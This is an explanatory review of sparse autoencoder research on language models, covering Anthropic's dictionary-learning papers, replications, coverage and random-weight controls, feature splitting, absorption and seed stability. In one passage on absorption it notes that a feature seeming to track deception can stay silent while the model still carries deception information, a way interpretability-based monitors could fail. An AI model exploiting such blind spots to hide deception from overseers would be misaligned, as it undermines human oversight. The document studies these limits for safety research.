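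Someone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed this feature, because no neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The team checked the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron, and across all the neurons only one passage contained Arabic script. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons. 27 of them have weights with an absolute value of at least 0.1, and the three largest weights by absolute value are negative.

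Features for DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew passed similar tests, though the correlations ranged from 0.80 for DNA to 0.38 for base64. The team attributed the low base64 figure mostly to their score, which also counted hexadecimal strings, even though those have their own feature. They said they had cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. A program can recognise Arabic characters, but it would be much harder to write one that recognises text about fantasy games, which another feature responds to.

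### How interpretable is a typical feature?

For a fairer sample, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's range of activation strengths into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from every interval, since many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you see only their strongest activations. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The 14-point scale gave up to 3 points for his confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the boosted tokens fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was.

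The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A 0 means Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. A somewhat different rubric probably wouldn't close a gap this large, but the scores rest on one person's judgement, and he had helped write the rubric.

Anthropic's language model Claude 2 then scored many more features, using a version of the autointerpretability procedure that also sampled weak activations. Features again scored higher than neurons. In a second test, Claude used its description of a feature to judge which tokens the feature makes more likely. Half of the tokens it was given were ones the feature makes more likely and half were random, so guessing would score 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons.

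The activation scores are sensitive to the choice of test passages, half of which the team had picked from across the feature's active range. When they reweighted the passages to match ordinary text, many features' scores fell to nearly zero, while neurons' scores fell less. A typical feature fires on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all of the weight went to passages where it did not fire, and a few wrong predictions that it would fire greatly lowered the score. The team regarded the reweighting as correct in principle but unhelpful, because it favours descriptions of when a feature doesn't fire.

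### Nanda's replication

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside the company, to comment on the paper, and he replicated its main result. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes how he trained an SAE with 16,384 features on a different one-layer model, which had 2,048 neurons, in about 12 hours on a single GPU. Of the first eight ordinary features he looked at, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines and one that fires on phrases like "and I" and predicts "'ll". The sample is tiny, but he did not choose these features for being easy to interpret.

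He also found that about 92% of the ordinary features were spread over many neurons, and only 4% came mostly from one. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, which supports Anthropic's decision to keep the two separate.

Surprisingly, about 60% of the dictionary's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and these rare features made no apparent sense. Nearly all of them had the same encoder direction, so 95% of them fired at once on one input, yet their decoder directions looked unrelated. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, found the same encoder direction. When Nanda forbade that direction, a new cluster of rare features formed along another one. Removing the rare features hardly affected performance.

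Because the direction kept recurring, Nanda suspected that it reflected something real about the language model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead explained it as a by-product of training, in which the L1 penalty suppresses some features before they learn to represent anything useful. The encoder subtracts a fixed bias from every activation, so neurons that are almost always inactive give it a nearly constant input. Training can lower a useless feature's output by putting weights of the opposite sign on those neurons, which works like a more negative threshold. All the useless features change in this way, so they end up with the same direction.

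The size of a dictionary can also be misleading, because most of the features in Anthropic's very wide SAEs, as in Nanda's, were in this cluster.

### How much of the layer do the features cover?

Readable features might still leave out most of what the layer does. To measure this, the team replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and looked at the language model's loss:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

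Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss with the MLP activations set to zero. Coverage is 100% if the reconstruction works as well as the original and 0% if it is no better than having no MLP layer. The 4,096-feature dictionary reached 79%, and the largest reached 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues thought these percentages were overestimates. Setting a whole layer to zero does unusual damage, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

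In Nanda's replication, the SAE had a coverage of 92%, but replacing every activation with the average activation, which contains no information about the text, already scored 25%. Measured from that baseline, his 92% becomes 89%. Nobody has reported the same baseline for Anthropic's model, but if it were also 25%, Anthropic's 79% would become 72%. The correction is modest. A separate difficulty is that recovering the last few per cent may require a very large number of rare features.

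Coverage also doesn't measure how much of the layer people understand, because the reconstruction uses the features' exact strengths even if their descriptions are wrong. A stricter test would rebuild the activations from strengths that a language model predicted from the descriptions alone. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one passage of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 features, and didn't try it.

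Later results suggest that reconstruction can improve without the features getting better. Anthropic suspected that the L1 penalty caused some of the missing coverage by making features too weak, so the team tried a penalty that levels off for strong features. Coverage improved at the same level of sparsity, but the features became much harder to interpret, and some fired on more than 10% of tokens. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random ones still explained 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

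### Do the features describe the model or its text?

An SAE might find a feature for Arabic script simply because the text contains Arabic script. Any network that passes on information about its input will have some of the text's structure in its activations, even if it has learned nothing.

To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of their transformer, which kept the same set of weights but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text, such as computer code. The team couldn't make much sense of the second group, and concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

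But in the automated scoring, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained one, according to the paper's appendix. "Towards Monosemanticity" attributes this to single-token features, which are trivially easy to describe and predict, and which are more common in the shuffled model. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher than the shuffled model's, which did about as well as polysemantic neurons. This explanation is reasonably convincing, but it means that features from a network that has learned nothing can have a high average score.

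The problem also appears in larger models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights. They scored each feature by giving a language model the feature's description and passages with marked tokens, then asking whether the marks fit the description. The trained and random versions had similar scores in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest. Scores dropped to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so the network's input did not show which tokens were the same.

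The control suggests that the scores come from structure in the network's input. If each token has a consistent vector, even a random one, an SAE can find that structure, and random layers don't necessarily destroy it. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of new directions with the same strengths. Real transformers also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random MLPs seemed to preserve this kind of structure or even add to it.

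Heap and colleagues found that features from random and trained models differed in how many different tokens they responded to. Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few. In an untrained copy of the largest Pythia model, for example, one feature fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some had both a wide range and a good description. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores can't show that SAEs find something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing learned. They also write that automated scores had "discriminated effectively" between random and trained models in Anthropic's study, but the appendix to that study contradicts this, at least for the scores based on activations.

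The 2023 Pythia paper had no control with an untrained model, so its autointerpretability scores can't show that its features reflect anything the models learned. Its feature-swapping experiment is better evidence because it measured changes in the model's predictions. Effects on predictions are also the better evidence for Anthropic's features. In the test of which tokens a feature boosts, the median score was 74% for the trained model's features, 53% for its neurons and 50% for features from the shuffled model. The shuffled model's features could hardly have scored above chance, because their output weights were shuffled, so the useful comparison is with the neurons.

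## Does a larger dictionary reveal a model's true features?

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer model, so they could see what happens to a feature as the dictionary grows. Their clearest example is base64. In the dictionary of 512 features, one feature fires on every token of a base64 string. In the dictionary of 4,096, three features fire on base64: one mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on strings that encode readable text. The dictionary of 16,384 has many more base64 features. The team called this feature splitting.

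The digit feature helps predict the next token, even though any character can follow any other in random base64, because of how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so "89" becomes one token and never "8" followed by "9". If the current token is a single digit, the next one can't start with a digit. The digit and letter features make nearly the same tokens more likely, but the digit feature gives much less weight to digits.

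The third feature was harder to work out. It responds strongly to tokens such as "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers decoded the passages that most activated each of the three features, and found readable text only in the third feature's passages.

One of the larger dictionaries splits "the" into over a hundred features, each responding mainly to that word in a different kind of text. Features for "the" also differ in how they affect predictions. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A narrower feature from a larger dictionary, for "the" in writing about machine learning, makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely.

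"Towards Monosemanticity" linked similar features across dictionaries of different sizes and found that features merge as well as split. A narrow feature can therefore come from several broad ones, so the pattern isn't a tree.

### The conjecture and its rivals

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which dictionary learning would find if the dictionary's size were unlimited. Many of these features would form tight clusters with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. A small dictionary would have to cover each cluster with one broad feature, giving a usable summary of the ideal set, and a larger dictionary would add detail. Researchers would therefore not need to know the correct number of features in advance.

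The paper allows two other readings. One is that the L1 penalty creates narrow features that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics text" as two perpendicular directions, each active at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each incurs a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. An SAE with a single feature for "the in physics text", pointing along the sum, reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This lowers the penalty by 29%, which favors learning the combined feature if the SAE has room for it.

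Bricken and colleagues nevertheless thought many of the narrow features were probably real. A model with separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects, raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text lets the model predict more precisely which nouns come next.

The other reading is that some features are continuous families. If a model stored an angle as a point on a circle, one dictionary might divide the circle into 8 arcs and another into 800, and neither would be the correct number of features. Features would then keep splitting as the dictionary grew.

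If larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features, separately trained dictionaries should become more similar as they grow, and narrow features shouldn't be combinations of broad ones.

### Agreement between two models

Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" gives some evidence on whether separately trained models yield the same features. The team trained a second one-layer transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed, the number that determines a network's random starting weights. They trained a matching SAE on it and looked for each feature's closest counterpart by comparing activation strengths over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic-script feature had a counterpart with a correlation of 0.91.

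This makes it unlikely that most features are accidents of one training run. But at a correlation of 0.72, one feature accounts for only about half of the variation in the other, and half of the features had weaker matches. The comparison with neurons also favours features somewhat, because each feature had thousands of candidates for its best match, while each neuron had 512.

Agreement between the two SAEs also can't show that the features are the model's own units. The two transformers had the same architecture and were trained on the same text, and the two SAEs had the same L1 penalty. If that penalty favors a combined feature for "the in physics text", both SAEs will learn it whether or not either transformer uses it.

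### Are narrow features made of broad ones?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture more directly. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They then added features one at a time from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now counted twice.

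A small dictionary summarizes some of what a larger one contains and misses the rest. Features in the larger dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. In the step from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was noticeably higher on text where that feature was active.

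This is compatible with an ideal set of features that larger dictionaries gradually fill in. The team's second experiment is more of a problem for the conjecture. They trained another SAE to reconstruct the 49,152 feature directions of the first, using a dictionary of only 2,304 "meta-features" with about four active for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

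The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, as expected from the penalty argument. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one can reduce the penalty by learning all nine combinations, such as "blue square".

However, the meta-features explained only 55% of the variation in the feature directions, so much of the average narrow feature is not a sum of broad ones. The Einstein feature may well include something specific to Einstein. The meta-features also come from another SAE whose size the researchers chose, so there is no more reason to think that they are the basic units. Leask and colleagues say that their methods don't identify such units, and that they are unsure whether any exist. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

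### Absorption

Splitting is often harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) give the example of one feature that fires on words starting with "l" and another that fires on words starting with "L". Anyone who wants to detect both can find the two features and combine them. The paper focuses on a worse problem, which it calls absorption, where a broad feature stops firing on certain cases because a narrower feature covers them instead.

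They found one case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. The "short" feature's direction includes a component of "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the "starts with S" feature's. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as the "starts with S" feature normally would.

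To confirm this, the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated features one at a time. Ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other. But if they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature's direction before ablating it, the effect was no longer significant. The model was using the information about the letter S even though the feature that appeared to represent it did not activate.

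A toy experiment shows why this happens. Chanin and colleagues made artificial data from four perpendicular ground-truth features and trained an SAE with four features on it. When the ground-truth features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that the second ground-truth feature could fire only when the first did, just as a word can be "short" only if it starts with S. The SAE learned one feature for "first but not second" and another whose direction was the sum of both. When both ground-truth features fire, this gives a total strength of 1.41 instead of 2, the same saving as for "the in physics text".

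Absorption is a more serious problem for the conjecture than combined features. Nine colour-shape features need more dictionary entries than six separate features, so they appear only when the dictionary has entries to spare. Absorption needs no extra entries, so even a dictionary of exactly the right size can be wrong. Since the wrong features also incur a lower penalty, separate runs should learn the same ones.

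Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They measured it only on first-letter features and probably undercounted it there, because they ignored cases where several narrow features together replaced the broad one or where the broad feature still fired weakly. Absorption is a concern for monitoring because, even if a feature seems to track deception, the model may have information about deception when that feature doesn't fire.

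One response is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues proposed in 2025. Its dictionary consists of nested parts, and each part must rebuild the activation using only its own features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with 16,384 features, 512 of them in the innermost part.

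Suppose "starts with S" is in the innermost part and "short" is further out. The inner part still has to rebuild activations for the word "short" without the "short" feature, so "starts with S" has to fire. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption, with slightly worse reconstruction. This protection depends on the broad feature being in an inner part without the narrow one, because training still favors absorption when both are in the same part.

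### One model, many dictionaries

Anthropic's comparison changed both the transformer and the SAE, so either could have caused the disagreements. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model, the text and its order the same, and changed only the SAE's random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

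The two SAEs shared 42% of their features when trained with 32,768 features on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% when trained with 131,000 features on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features were easy to describe. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1.

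Larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage of their features between seeds, whereas one would expect a larger percentage if they were approaching a single ideal set. But these were TopK SAEs. The percentage was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those of 2023, and earlier studies had found over 90% of features shared between seeds in smaller dictionaries for GPT-2, so the low percentages don't carry over to the 2023 dictionaries.

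More training data helps, but it is unclear how far. Ghosh and colleagues used the same strict test to compare SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, including those for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features for a whole batch of inputs instead of for each one.

| Training activations | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, L1 |
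|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the features did, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same features. Absorption did not consistently fall with more data. The percentages may also make the method look better than it is, because the SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely otherwise.

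Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply to Paulo and Belrose in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

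The unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they fired less often. Their descriptions also tended to be shallower, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

The unstable features of different SAEs also lay in much the same region of activation space, even though their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave each of 80 ground-truth features its own direction and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each SAE divided the plane differently.

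This looks a lot like the continuous-family reading, at least for a minority of features. The region is reproducible, but there may be no single correct list of directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues claim only to have shown one way instability can arise, not that it explains every unstable feature.

More training didn't remove the instability either. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features (0.3% to 0.6%), but at similar sparsity they explained 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

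Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, although automated feature descriptions could still score highly. Agreement between seeds therefore detects something that average interpretability scores miss. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that a feature may recur across runs and still have the wrong description.

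### The hope of a complete account

If an ideal set of features existed and SAEs could find it, researchers might one day list everything a model represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Anthropic's largest published attempt to scale the method, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. Many features were far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One responded to errors in code across several programming languages. Another responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to images of it. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model claimed to be the bridge.

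Features continued to split at this scale. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had earthquake features that had no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

Even a dictionary of 34 million features left large gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features, and about 65% of the features in their largest dictionary were dead. A list of features can't serve as a list of what the model knows, because features can combine to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large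 non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

The team thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has, and that finding all of them in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had taken. They concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

Neel Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's 2023 result, said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team had changed course. It now favours work that researchers can test on safety problems in current models.
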